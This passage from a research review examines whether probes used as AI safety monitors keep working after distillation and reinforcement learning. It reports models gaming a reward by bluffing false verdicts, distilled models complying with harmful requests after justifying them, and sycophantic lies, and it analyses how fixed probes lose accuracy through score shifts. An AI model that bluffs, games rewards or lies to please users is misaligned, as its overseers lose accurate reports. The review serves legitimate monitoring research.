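- fixed probe: √2 · Φ⁻¹(0.897) = 1.79
- refitted probe: √2 · Φ⁻¹(0.930) = 2.09

The fixed probe therefore keeps 1.79/2.09, or 86%, of the separation that a new probe finds. If the clouds were round, a 35.1° rotation would have left it with cos 35.1°, or 82%. The fixed probe's AUC is 0.897, slightly above the 0.886 that the rule predicts.

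The paper reports 88% for this case. It calculates the share for each of the eight test groups and then averages the shares, whereas the calculation above averages the AUCs first. The results differ because the conversion to d′ is nonlinear and because the average of several ratios is not the ratio of the averages. Suppose there were only two test groups. In one, both probes score 0.95, so the share is 100%. In the other, the fixed probe scores 0.80 and the refitted one 0.90, so the share is 66%. The average share is 83%, but the average AUCs, 0.875 and 0.925, give a share of 80%.

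Neither figure is precise. The interval around the paper's 88% extends 19 points in each direction, so the Llama result alone is compatible with the cos θ rule. The evidence for a real departure from the rule comes from the four distilled models together, which kept 98%, 88%, 92% and 95%, each 6 to 16 points more than its angle predicts. Two of the instruction-tuned models kept more than predicted and two kept less. Tsatsos calls the pattern exploratory, which seems right given that it is based on four models.

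### What the probes respond to

The results so far show that the probes respond to much the same thing in a base model and its successors. That thing depends heavily on the training prompts, and there are good reasons to doubt that it is harmfulness. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied classifiers of the kind that several earlier papers had proposed as safety filters. They recorded the last layer's activation at the last token of each prompt and trained a support vector machine (another method for drawing a boundary between two classes) to separate malicious requests from ordinary ones. It was at least 98% accurate on new prompts from the same datasets. A simple classifier based on counts of words and short phrases was nearly as accurate, usually scoring above 95%.

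The classifiers then failed on malicious requests from other datasets. One trained on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 99.5% accurate on data like its training data but caught only 29% of the requests in HarmBench and 42% of those in AdvBench, two standard collections of harmful requests. To find out what it had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of such requests but keep the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". With Alpaca as the source of ordinary requests, the Llama classifier still labeled about four in five of these harmless requests malicious. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the classifier correctly labeled at least 96% of them harmless. It had evidently learned the form of the requests more than their content. Classifiers trained on base models failed on new datasets in much the same way as those trained on the instruction-tuned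 versions.

XSTest makes this shortcut harder because the alarming words and much of the phrasing occur in both classes. The best text-only classifier, which counts sequences of three to five characters, reached an AUC of 0.728. A classifier using single words reached 0.679, and one using prompt length reached 0.508, about the same as guessing. The probes on the base models reached 0.878 to 0.931 and beat the best text classifier in every test group of every family. On these prompts, then, the activations contain information about safety beyond what the vocabulary provides.

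Much of this advantage disappears on the independent prompts, where the text-only classifier, also trained on XSTest, has an AUC of 0.640. The last two columns of the table show how many prompts the fixed probe flags on the base model at its default threshold, an estimated probability of 0.5.

| Base model | Fixed probe on base | Fixed probe on distilled | Refitted probe on distilled | Toxic prompts flagged | Benign but alarming prompts flagged |
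|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.747 | 0.737 | 0.746 | 67% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.669 | 0.711 | 0.713 | 59% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.702 | 0.713 | 0.724 | 70% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.840 | 0.825 | 0.847 | 81% | 29% |

The probe on Llama-3.1-8B beats the text baseline by only 0.03, and their uncertainty intervals overlap. The probe on Qwen2.5-32B beats it by 0.20. All four probes flag between 29% and 42% of the benign prompts that sound harmful, but at most 3% of the ordinary Alpaca instructions. Many evaluations use only toxic prompts and ordinary instructions. Such a test would have given every probe an AUC of at least 0.944 and would not have revealed the false positives on harmful-sounding prompts.

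The Llama row shows that a probe can transfer well without classifying well. On the distilled model, the fixed probe scores 0.711 and the refitted one 0.713, so the fixed probe transfers almost perfectly. But neither is good at telling a harmful request from one that only sounds harmful.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a probe's score depends mostly on how dangerous the topic sounds and only a little on what the user wants done. A request to spread malware scores 8, and a request to analyse malware for a company's security team scores 7. A request for help with shoplifting scores 4, and a request for help preventing it scores 3. Within each topic the harmful request scores higher, but the AUC is only 0.75 because the malware analysis request scores higher than the shoplifting request. Any threshold low enough to flag the shoplifting request will also flag the malware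 analysis request. If distillation leaves all four scores unchanged, the probe has transferred perfectly but still makes the same mistakes. Comparing AUCs before and after distillation can't reveal the problem, because both are 0.75.

*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tested difference-of-means probes on five instruction-tuned models, two of them with modified refusal behaviour. The probes, trained on AdvBench and Alpaca, separated broad collections of harmful and harmless requests with AUCs of 0.996 to 0.999. Schwarz also had language models write pairs of requests on the same topic and in similar words, one asking for harmful help and the other for legitimate work, and reviewed and labelled every pair by hand. On the main set of 70 pairs, the AUCs fell to between 0.701 and 0.860, although the harmful request still scored higher than its partner in 83% to 93% of pairs. At their original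 thresholds, the probes caught at least 94% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones.

This result also helps address a doubt about the findings of Wang and colleagues. HarmBench and AdvBench contain only malicious requests, so a probe's accuracy on them is the share that score above the old threshold. A probe could have low accuracy because all its scores dropped on the new dataset, even if it still ranked malicious requests above harmless ones. Thresholds do carry over badly. In Tsatsos's study, a threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts. But Schwarz found a large drop in AUC, which does not depend on the threshold.

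The training data may be more at fault than the activations. For three of the models, Schwarz trained new probes on the matched pairs, and they reached AUCs of 0.980 to 0.995 on held-out pairs. The activations therefore contain information that separates the two kinds of request, and a probe can learn to use it if the training data require it. However, a word-count classifier trained on the same pairs reached 0.955, so even carefully matched requests can largely be told apart by their wording.

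Tsatsos also tried to inspect the concept direction by passing it through the part of the model that converts final activations into scores for possible next tokens. In Qwen2.5-14B, the tokens at the unsafe end included "anonymous", "sex" and "contraception" before distillation and "anonymous" and "privacy" after it. These subjects come up in the unsafe prompts, but not all of them are harmful. The method produced only unreadable fragments for two of the four model families, and Tsatsos does not rely on it.

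### From prompts to behaviour

A filter built on a probe may flag more benign prompts after distillation, even if the probe's AUC barely changes. On the base models, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign but alarming prompts. On the distilled models, the same probes with the same threshold flagged 38% to 68%. Since AUC changed by at most 0.042, distillation most likely raised the scores of benign and toxic prompts alike, pushing more benign prompts over the threshold. A developer who reuses one of these probes should expect to reset the threshold using examples from the new model.

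Another limit is the use of raw prompts, without the markers that surround requests to deployed chat and reasoning models. Those markers could change the activations.

A larger limitation is that Tsatsos didn't measure behaviour, which can differ greatly between models with similar probe results. The fixed probe separates unsafe from safe prompts well in both Llama successors, with an AUC of 0.897 on the distilled model and 0.925 on the chat model. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, tested both models on harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench. The chat model complied with 0.7% of them and the distilled model with 44%. The distilled model was allowed longer outputs because it reasons first, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

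A model can recognise that a request is harmful without refusing it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions in activation space, and that pushing a model along the refusal direction tends to make it refuse without changing its judgement of whether the request is harmful. A probe on the prompt also uses only activations from before the reasoning begins, and a reasoning model can go wrong after that point. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on long chains of mathematical reasoning consistently weakened refusals. The fine-tuned models often opened with warnings, then justified helping ("for educational purposes") and finally gave the harmful details. Such self-justification appeared in 67% of responses, compared with 31% after training on the same problems and solutions without the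 reasoning, and 6% before fine-tuning.

Finally, these results cover only distilled reasoning models, not models trained by reinforcement learning. All four distilled models come from one developer, one teacher and one recipe, and all the bases belong to the Qwen2.5 or Llama-3.1 series. The recipe is popular with good reason, as DeepSeek reports that its distilled models outperform small models it trained directly with reinforcement learning (*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, 2026).

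## Probes held fixed through reinforcement learning

Only a few researchers have applied a fixed probe to models trained by reinforcement learning. Tsatsos tested harmfulness probes in a preliminary run. Ravulapalli and Chadha tracked a probe through training on code. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained models with rewards that taught some of them to give false answers. The three studies started from different kinds of model.

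| What the probe reads | Model it was fitted on | Training between the two models |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a prompt is harmful | Four base models (Llama-3.1-8B and three Qwen2.5 models) | Reinforcement learning alone, number of steps not given |
| Which task belongs to which entity | Olmo-3-7B, a base model | GRPO with a coding reward, probably about 2,400 steps |
| Whether a conclusion follows from given rules | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct after further fine-tuning on such problems | 100 or 160 steps of GRPO |

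### Models that barely moved

Tsatsos used one checkpoint for each of the four base models, taken from SimpleRL-Zoo, a public collection of base models trained on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, with no supervised fine-tuning first. The base probe's AUC changed by at most 0.002, which looks like excellent transfer.

But the activations had hardly changed either. On the same prompt, a base model's activations before and after reinforcement learning had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998, which is an angle of about one degree at most. The distance between them was 0.6% to 1.8% of their length. The concept direction for harmfulness turned by less than three degrees (cosine similarity of at least 0.999). In the same run, distillation turned activations by roughly 16° to 38° on average.

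A fixed probe was almost certain to pass under these conditions, because by the cos θ rule, a rotation of less than three degrees reduces the separation between the classes by about 0.1%. A probe that detected only prompt length would also have passed, as would one overfitted to chance features of the base model's activations. Tsatsos therefore left these models out of the main study.

The run may not even show that these models changed little, because it applied the probe only to short questions about safety, using activations from before the model had written anything. Training on mathematics could have moved the activations further on mathematics problems or in the middle of a chain of reasoning, and the run did not measure either.

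### A probe that slowly loses accuracy

The coding run changed its model enough for a meaningful test of the probe. In Ravulapalli and Chadha's task, a prompt lists several pairs, such as "Anna: paint" and "Omar: file", continues with some distracting text and ends with "The task for Omar is:". The probe reads the residual stream at the last token and predicts Omar's task. New pairs are drawn at random for every prompt, so the name alone doesn't reveal the task. Guessing among all 25 possible tasks would be right 4% of the time. With ten pairs in the prompt, a probe that could detect which tasks were present, but not which name each belonged to, would be right 10% of the time.

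The fixed probe's score fell at every later checkpoint, from 86.4% to 71.4%. It ended well below the refitted probe's 79.2% but was still far better than guessing.

We can't attribute the gap between the two probes to rotation alone, because part of it may come from a shift. The probe scores each of the 25 tasks and picks the one with the highest score, so a shift can change its answer. Suppose "file" scores 3.0 and "paint" scores 2.6, so the probe correctly picks "file". Training then adds the same vector to every activation. Each task has its own weights, so this vector might add 0.1 to the score for "file" and 0.7 to the score for "paint". The probe now picks "paint", although no direction has rotated and the model has lost no information. Refitting the probe would correct the error by changing the offsets.

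The refitted probe's own drop in performance is just as ambiguous. The model may have lost some of the information, or it may encode the information at a different layer or in a form that a probe needs more examples to learn. Ravulapalli and Chadha conclude only that a fixed probe becomes less compatible with later checkpoints.

A second analysis in the same paper seems to conflict with the first. Over 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code, the model's own accuracy on prompts with ten pairs fell from 59% to 51%, but a refitted probe showed no trend. Both analyses probably describe the same training, because the paper lists only one model trained by reinforcement learning on code, but they appear to use different checkpoints. The first analysis has p-values that match a series of seven checkpoints, while the second uses five. With five points, an exact rank test can give a p-value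 below 0.05 only if accuracy falls at every checkpoint after the first. One pair of neighbouring checkpoints in the wrong order raises the p-value to 0.08. The test could therefore easily miss a modest decline, and Ravulapalli and Chadha warn that the lack of a trend does not prove the information stayed constant.

They also found that pushing activations towards the task the probe had decoded recovered part of the model's lost accuracy. This suggests that at least some of the information was still usable, although it does not explain why the model had stopped using it.

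Another of their comparisons uses the four public stages of OLMo-2-7B: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, the model after DPO, and the final model after RLVR. On 400 prompts of the same kind, the base model made 194 errors. Supervised fine-tuning cut this to 58, DPO to 49 and RLVR to 48. A probe's accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953 after supervised fine-tuning and then levelled off. So most of the change in both behaviour and probe accuracy came before any reinforcement learning. The stages differ in data and length as well as in method, so the comparison can't show that reinforcement learning changes the model less for the same amount of training. The raw data behind the stage comparison and the coding run are not yet public.

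### A reward that teaches bluffing

In the coding run, the reward was unrelated to the property that the probe read. Bottman and Oblomkov tested the opposite case, in which the reward acts directly on the answer to the question the probe is meant to answer.

The study starts from a problem with rewarding models for checking code. Tests can prove that a program has a bug, but they can't prove that it has none, so a reward for the verdict "this program is correct" will sometimes reinforce a false verdict. The probe experiments imitate this situation with logic problems, each made up of facts, rules and a goal. For example, if A and B are true, A and B together imply C, and C implies D, then the goal D is derivable. If the last rule is changed to "E implies D" and nothing establishes E, D is no longer derivable. The study creates every underivable problem by changing a derivable one in this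 way, which keeps the facts, the number of rules and the length the same.

The model answers DERIVABLE and gives a proof, or answers UNDERIVABLE and lists everything that can be derived. A program can check both. The reward deliberately leaves a gap:

- DERIVABLE with a valid proof pays 1
- DERIVABLE without one pays 0.6
- UNDERIVABLE with a correct list pays r, which varies between runs
- UNDERIVABLE with an incorrect list pays nothing

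On an underivable problem, bluffing by answering DERIVABLE always earns a reward of 0.6. An honest attempt earns r only if the list is correct, and the starting model got the list right 77% of the time.

In one run, r was 0.621, so an honest attempt earned an average reward of 0.77 × 0.621, or about 0.48. If a group of eight answers contains four bluffs and four honest attempts, of which three are correct, the average reward is 0.533. This study's version of GRPO subtracts the average but does not divide by the standard deviation, so each bluff gets an advantage of +0.067, each correct attempt +0.088 and the failed attempt −0.533. The advantages sum to −0.27 for the honest attempts and +0.27 for the bluffs. Before training, the model gave the honest verdict on about 99% of underivable problems. That share fell to 85% after 20 steps, 1% after 40 steps and zero from step 60 onwards.

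The model stayed honest when an honest attempt earned more reward than a bluff. With r at 2.329, it gave the honest verdict on at least 99% of underivable problems throughout. Slightly below the break-even point, honesty fell in some runs and then recovered, because practice improved the model's lists until honest attempts earned more than bluffs. Bottman and Oblomkov confirmed this explanation with a control they call the lottery, which rewards UNDERIVABLE at random with the same average as at the start, so better lists don't increase the reward. Every lottery run below the break-even point collapsed into bluffing.

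### Right ranking, wrong threshold

Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a logistic regression probe to the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, just before the model gives its verdict. They did this after supervised fine-tuning on logic problems but before any reinforcement learning, so the experiment tests transfer from a specialised instruct model, not from a base model. They chose layer 27 because the probe was most accurate there on the starting model, at 99%. They then applied the probe unchanged to the final checkpoint of each run.

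The table shows six of the runs on problems with two-level proofs. The first column gives the average value of an honest attempt at the start of training, divided by the value of a bluff.

| Honest attempt ÷ bluff | Honest verdicts at the end | Refitted probe, accuracy | Fixed probe, accuracy | Fixed probe, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0% | 97.5% | 50.8% | 0.916 |
| 0.80 | 0% | 97.5% | 64.2% | 0.976 |
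| 0.95, lottery | 1% | 97.9% | 72.5% | 0.987 |
| 0.93 | 35% | 98.3% | 87.1% | 0.999 |
| 0.95 | 68% | 97.9% | 91.2% | 0.998 |
| 3.00 | 100% | 99.6% | 99.2% | 1.000 |

In the first row, the fixed probe's accuracy is no better than chance, yet it ranks a derivable problem above an underivable one almost 92% of the time. Ten runs from this starting model collapsed, six of them under the lottery. In those runs, the probe's AUC was between 0.92 and 0.99, but at its old threshold it misclassified 55% to 98% of the underivable problems as derivable.

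A positive score means the probe classifies a problem as derivable. Underivable problems averaged between −9 and −18 in the runs that ended honest, and between +2 and +13 in the collapsed runs. Derivable problems in the collapsed runs still scored higher, averaging +22 to +27, so the two classes remained apart, but the probe now classified most underivable problems as derivable. This is the same shift described earlier, though much larger than in the distilled models.

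The first and last rows used the same starting model, algorithm and number of steps, and differed only in r. Fixed probes can evidently keep working at their original threshold after 100 steps of reinforcement learning. The outcome here depended on whether the reward pushed the model's answers away from the truth, so a developer who knew only that the successor had been through 100 steps of GRPO could not have predicted the outcome.

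Shift does not explain the whole loss. If we treat the scores as Gaussian with equal spread, the AUC of 0.916 in the first row corresponds to a d′ of about 1.95, and the refitted probe's accuracy of 97.5% corresponds to a d′ of about 3.9. The fixed probe therefore kept only about half of the available separation, while the fixed probes on the distilled models kept at least 88%. This estimate is rough because the test set has 240 problems and the refitted probe got only six wrong, but it suggests that when the classes start far apart, a probe can lose much of its separation and still have an AUC above 0.9.

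Much of that loss may be specific to the layer. Probes fitted at layer 25 kept an AUC of at least 0.99 in all ten collapsed runs. However, layer 27 was the better choice on the starting model, so nobody would have known in advance to prefer layer 25.

The pattern held on harder problems with three-level proofs. The probe was weaker to begin with, at 90% accuracy, and its AUC was 0.895 to 0.953 in the six runs that collapsed. Bottman and Oblomkov also trained models on code and grade-school mathematics but report no probe results for those.

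### Does the collapsed model still know the answer?

Bottman and Oblomkov conclude that the collapsed models still represent the truth but have stopped reporting it, and they give this as a reason to call the behaviour bluffing. A fixed probe is better evidence for this than a refitted one. Refitting uses the correct labels for the collapsed model's activations and can pick out any direction, in a space of thousands of dimensions, that separates them, whereas the fixed probe's direction was set before the model learned to bluff. The matched problems also make it unlikely that the probe is just detecting particular words or prompt length.

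It is unclear whether the probe learned to detect the truth or the answer the model was about to give. The starting model answered nearly every problem correctly, so the two were almost the same in the probe's training data. Because the probe reads the last token before the answer, it could be measuring how strongly the model leans towards DERIVABLE.

This would explain the shift, since a collapsed model leans towards DERIVABLE on every problem. It could also explain why the AUC stayed high, if the model leans slightly less strongly on underivable problems but never by enough to change its answer. Another measurement in the paper fits this account. Before reinforcement learning, an update on a derivable problem moved the verdict on underivable problems about as much as an update on an underivable problem did. Bottman and Oblomkov compare this to shifting one bias that both classes share.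 If the probe's direction contains that bias, one would expect a shift along that direction.

Testing the probe on problems that the starting model got wrong could distinguish the two readings, by showing whether the probe's output matches the correct answer or the model's answer. The paper doesn't report this test. On either reading, the activations of a collapsed model contain information about the correct answer that its verdict no longer conveys. An auditor could recover most of this information by resetting the threshold with some labelled examples.

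The stronger claim that the model knows the answer and suppresses it would need evidence that later computation still uses the information. No one has tested this by intervening on these models' activations. One of the runs that recovered fell to 6% honest verdicts at step 80 and returned to 81% by step 120 under the same reward. This recovery is easier to explain if the model kept the distinction throughout, but forty steps of training might also have been enough to rebuild it.

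### Why refitted probes can't settle the matter

Some of the most quotable results about probes and reinforcement learning come from studies that never applied a fixed probe. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared Qwen3-0.6B with a public third-party checkpoint trained from it with GRPO on grade-school mathematics. Refitted probes perfectly separated 200 mathematics problems from 200 factual questions of similar length in both models (AUC 1.00). But the two models' concept directions had an average cosine of only 0.453 (63°) across the layers, and as low as 0.17 (80°) in the middle layers.

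Nabi takes this as a warning against methods that extract a direction before reinforcement learning and rely on it throughout. The warning is reasonable, but the study does not show that the old probe would have failed, because classes with an AUC of 1.00 can be arbitrarily far apart. If d′ was 5 before training, the cos θ rule gives an AUC of 0.95 after a 63° rotation and 0.73 after an 80° rotation. If d′ was 8, the AUCs would be 0.99 and 0.84. Real probes can do better or worse than the rule, depending on the shape of the data.

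Many directions can separate classes that are this easy to tell apart. Even within the starting model, Nabi found that the difference of means and the weights of a logistic regression both separated the classes almost perfectly, yet their cosine averaged 0.85 and was about 0.73 in one of the middle layers. A classifier that used only word counts reached an AUC of 0.991, so the probes may have been detecting little more than the vocabulary of mathematics. The study also has no control directions, so it can't show whether this direction turned more than others did.

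It is unclear why the activations moved so much. In the last layer, activations for the same prompt had an average cosine of 0.49 between the two models, compared with 0.9998 in the SimpleRL-Zoo run. Nabi did not train the checkpoint and doesn't know its learning rate or the number of steps. The starting point is also uncertain, because Alibaba publishes Qwen3-0.6B both as a pretrained base model and as a post-trained one, and the paper is not explicit about which one Nabi used. If the GRPO checkpoint was trained from the other version, the measured rotation would include the effects of all of Alibaba's post-training. The result shows that a refitted probe can be perfect despite a large rotation, but it is weak evidence that GRPO caused the rotation.

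Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, draw the opposite conclusion from similar evidence. They used 13 checkpoints from the RLVR stage of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, from step 200 to step 2,600. They inserted a mistake into an early step of the model's correct arithmetic solutions, for example by adding 3 to a number, and had the model write the rest. They trained a new probe at each checkpoint to distinguish corrupted solutions from clean ones by reading a later number that depended on the mistake. The AUC stayed between 0.798 and 0.840, a range no larger than the uncertainty in a single value. Two other kinds of mistake gave equally flat results. In a follow-up with more examples, the AUC at the best layer averaged 0.983 and varied by only 0.008.

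Bangera and Gupta infer that a probe trained to detect reasoning errors in the base model should transfer across RLVR checkpoints. That may well be true, but they show only that probes refitted to the checkpoints perform about equally well, which doesn't establish that a fixed probe would. In the bluffing experiments, the refitted probe was 97.5% accurate on a collapsed model, while the fixed probe was 50.8% accurate. Bangera and Gupta's checkpoints also begin at step 200 of RLVR, after the instruct model's earlier training, so they include neither a base model nor the model from which reinforcement learning started. And the model changed little across these checkpoints, with its first-attempt accuracy rising from 58.0% to 61.3%.

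The same study did find a change at the final answer, where a probe trained to tell early checkpoints from late ones reached an AUC of 0.93. The probe was close to chance on the intermediate steps. Bangera and Gupta conclude that RLVR alters the output but not the model's internal representation of arithmetic errors.

However, the difference at the final answer may come partly from the text before it. If an early and a late checkpoint phrase their solutions differently, their activations at the answer will differ too. As a control, the study makes the same comparison on the initial token vectors, before any layer has run, and finds no difference. This rules out differences in the answer token but not in the preceding text, because the initial vector contains no information about earlier tokens. The fixed-probe tests of harmfulness, entities and logic problems avoid this problem because they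 use the same prompts for every model.

### Does reinforcement learning move models less?

Several researchers have proposed reasons why reinforcement learning might leave a model's activations mostly unchanged. Tsatsos cites a 2025 study by Mukherjee and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning changes only about 5% to 30% of a model's parameters. Bottman and Oblomkov cite Shenfeld and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning makes a model forget less than supervised fine-tuning does because it keeps the model's output probabilities closer to the original's. They also cite Shi and colleagues, who reported in 2026 that reinforcement learning preserves a base model's features, while supervised fine-tuning adds new ones.

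The SimpleRL-Zoo run fits all of this. But a sparse update can still have a large effect. Five per cent of an eight-billion-parameter model is 400 million parameters, and whether a fixed probe still works depends more on where the activations move than on how many parameters changed.

A simple kind of update shows the difference. Suppose training changes one of a model's weight matrices from W to W + uvᵀ, where u and v are vectors. This is a rank-one update, the simplest change that a matrix can undergo. For an input x, the matrix's output changes by u(v·x), which always lies along u. If the result is added to the residual stream, and a probe with weights w reads it there, the score changes by

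(w·u)(v·x)

If u is at right angles to w, the probe's score doesn't change, however large the update is. If u has a component along w, and v·x is about the same for every prompt, every score moves by the same amount, so the AUC is unaffected but the threshold is wrong. Even the simplest possible update, which leaves almost every direction in the model untouched, can therefore ruin a particular monitor. The change in the collapsed models was more complicated, since their fixed probes also lost separation, but most of the damage came from this kind of shift in scores.

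Similar output probabilities don't guarantee that a probe will still work either, because similarity is usually averaged over many tokens. Bangera and Gupta cite a 2026 study by Meng and colleagues, which found that RLVR leaves the probabilities almost unchanged at most positions but changes them greatly at a few. Bottman and Oblomkov's training included a small penalty for moving away from the starting model, but the verdicts still reversed.

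These findings suggest that a fixed probe is most likely to fail at the positions where reinforcement learning changes the model's output. The bluffing experiments fit this well, because the probe read the token just before the verdict, and the reward had changed that verdict. The binding experiment fits only loosely because the reward was for writing code, but the model's answers to the binding questions got worse during training, and the probe read the position from which the model gave them. Neither study tested this directly by applying its fixed probe at other positions in the same prompts.

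The prediction also suggests that a probe would be least reliable if its own score were part of the reward. According to Bottman and Oblomkov, however, Fel and colleagues found in 2026 that such a probe stays largely reliable as long as no gradient passes through it. Without that gradient, training can't directly compute how to change the activations to improve the score.

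## Truthfulness probes on post-trained models

A fixed truth probe should keep working after post-training, because a model learns most of its facts in pretraining and later training puts little pressure on it to rearrange them. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) checked that the truth direction comes from pretraining. They trained four kinds of probe on statements about animals. On Llama-3.1-8B, every probe reached an AUC of 1.0. When they replaced the model's weights with random numbers, the AUCs fell to between 0.50 and 0.58. Most of the evidence on how post-training affects this direction comes from chat models, and much of it relies on refitted probes.

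### Simple facts on chat models

Du and colleagues ran the most direct test. They used six sets of 164 to 1,496 short statements about cities, Spanish words, inventors, animals, chemical symbols and general science. The sets include true statements, such as "Astatine has the symbol At", and false ones, such as "The giraffe is a crustacean".

They used causal tracing to choose the layer for the probes, which was layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 13 in Mistral-7B. Causal tracing means running a false statement through the model, replacing one activation with the activation from a matching true statement, and checking whether the model's answer moves from FALSE towards TRUE. Each probe was the difference of means at that layer, taken at the statement's last token. They trained it on five of the sets and tested it on the sixth, which covered a topic that was not in the training data.

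The table gives accuracy in per cent, with each family's instruction-tuned chat model as the successor.

| Test statements | Llama: fixed probe on base | Llama: fixed on successor | Llama: refitted on successor | Mistral: fixed probe on base | Mistral: fixed on successor | Mistral: refitted on successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.1 | 95.9 | 94.7 | 93.8 | 95.8 | 95.9 |
| Spanish words | 97.2 | 98.9 | 95.2 | 83.7 | 88.8 | 84.1 |
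| Inventors | 92.7 | 92.2 | 88.7 | 91.1 | 90.2 | 87.9 |
| Animals | 97.2 | 96.5 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.9 | 99.1 |
| Chemical symbols | 92.0 | 95.1 | 96.2 | 75.2 | 84.2 | 79.9 |
| General science | 77.1 | 80.9 | 82.5 | 75.1 | 76.3 | 76.1 |

On Mistral's city statements, the fixed probe scored 95.82% and the refitted one 95.90%. Across all twelve comparisons, the fixed probe lost accuracy only three times when moved from the base model to the chat model, each time by less than a percentage point. It also scored higher than the refitted probe in seven of the twelve. This can happen because neither probe was trained on the test topic, and the refitted one can fit patterns in its five training topics that don't hold for the sixth. Results were similar on the version of Llama post-trained only with supervised fine-tuning, where the two probes never differed by more than 2.2 points.

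Du and colleagues planned to include a version of Mistral with supervised fine-tuning only, but dropped it, and they report that it performed no better than guessing in the probe experiments. This is odd, because the same model judged most kinds of statement well in their causal tracing experiments. If the probes failed, omitting the model removed a possible counterexample.

They also tested whether the base model's truth direction still affects the chat model's answers. They added the direction to the chat model's activations and measured how far its TRUE-or-FALSE answer moved, on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means complete certainty in the opposite answer. For example, if the model's probability of TRUE minus its probability of FALSE averages −0.8 on false statements, and adding the direction raises this to +0.82, the effect is (0.82 + 0.8)/(1 + 0.8), or 0.90. For city statements,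 the base model's direction had an effect of 0.90 on Llama's chat model, and the chat model's own direction had an effect of 0.88. The effects of the two directions differed by at most 0.04 in both model families and on every topic. This suggests that the chat models still use something very close to the base model's truth direction when they answer.

The same procedure can show that a direction does not transfer from the base model to the chat model. Removing the Llama chat model's own refusal direction from its activations cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, while removing the base model's refusal direction instead left them at 95%.

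None of these successors is a reasoning model. The statements are also short and uncontroversial, and they give a model that has learned the answer no incentive to output a different one.

### Sycophantic lies

A model may lie to agree with a user. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) first asked a model multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics. They then repeated the questions after an invented biography in which the user claimed expertise and named a preferred answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the new answer as a sycophantic lie. They paired each lie with a control that had the same biography and question but a different preferred answer, and where the model kept its original answer.

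Probes trained on ordinary kinds of truth, such as definitions, logical inferences and facts about fictional worlds, recognised sycophantic lies better in base models than in chat models. The AUC was 0.74 for both the 70-billion- and 8-billion-parameter Llama base models, but 0.62 and 0.59 for their respective chat versions. Qwen models showed a similar pattern. Ying and colleagues conclude that post-training makes models represent sycophantic lying less like other kinds of untruth.

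This doesn't contradict Du and colleagues, because the direction for one kind of truth can stay fixed while the direction for another kind changes. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, each with a spread of 1 within every class. True and false factual statements differ on average by (4, 0) in both the base model and the chat model. Honest and sycophantic answers differ by (0.9, 3.9) in the base model and by (0.4, 4.0) in the chat model. A probe trained on factual statements uses only the first number, so it works equally well on those statements in both models, but its separation between honest and sycophantic answers falls from 0.9 to 0.4.

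| Probe reads | Facts, both models | Sycophancy, base model | Sycophancy, chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number only | 0.998 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Sum of both numbers | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The factual probe works equally well on facts before and after training, but its AUC on sycophantic lies falls by about as much as in the real models. The sycophancy direction turns by only 7°, from 77° to 84° away from the factual direction. As we saw earlier, a rotation of this size barely affects a well-aligned probe. It has a large effect here because the cosine of the angle changes slowly near 0° and quickly near 90°. A probe that already transfers poorly is therefore much more sensitive to further training than one that transfers well.

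The second row shows how one direction can still serve both purposes. Ying and colleagues found such a direction in the 70-billion-parameter chat model, where a probe trained on all kinds of truth together did well on each of them. But steering along a direction common to all kinds slightly worsened the model's answers, while steering along directions specific to one kind improved them. The common direction may be one that probes can read but the model doesn't use much.

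The comparison between base and chat models has two weaknesses as evidence about transfer. Ying and colleagues trained separate probes in each model, so they did not test whether a base model's sycophancy probe would work on its chat version. The lies also came from a model's own answers, which differ between a base model and its chat version, so either the two models processed different texts or one processed answers it had not generated.

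Ying and colleagues suggest that the new geometry may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but the kind of sycophancy they studied already appears in base models. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five families, from base models to finished chat models. Every base model already gave weight to a claim in the prompt, and more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable person's. Post-training introduced a separate behaviour, dropping an answer when the user objected afterwards. The lies that Ying and colleagues collected belong to the first type, since the user's opinion comes before the answer. Their geometry could still help explain how strongly a model defers.

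Yao and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Moskvoretskii and colleagues, who found a sycophancy direction that appears early in OLMo-3's pretraining and remains unchanged after post-training. This may well be a different direction from the one in Ying and colleagues' study, because a tendency to agree with users is a separate property from the falsity of a particular answer. If the directions were the same, the two findings would be hard to reconcile.

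### Inherited attention heads

Another way to look for inheritance is to find which parts of the network carry information about truth. Each attention layer has several heads, which independently gather information from earlier positions. In *The Truth Stays in the Family*, Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on each head's output at the end of an answer to predict whether the answer was faithful to the text or image supplied with the question. They called the probe's accuracy on held-out examples the head's "Truth Score".

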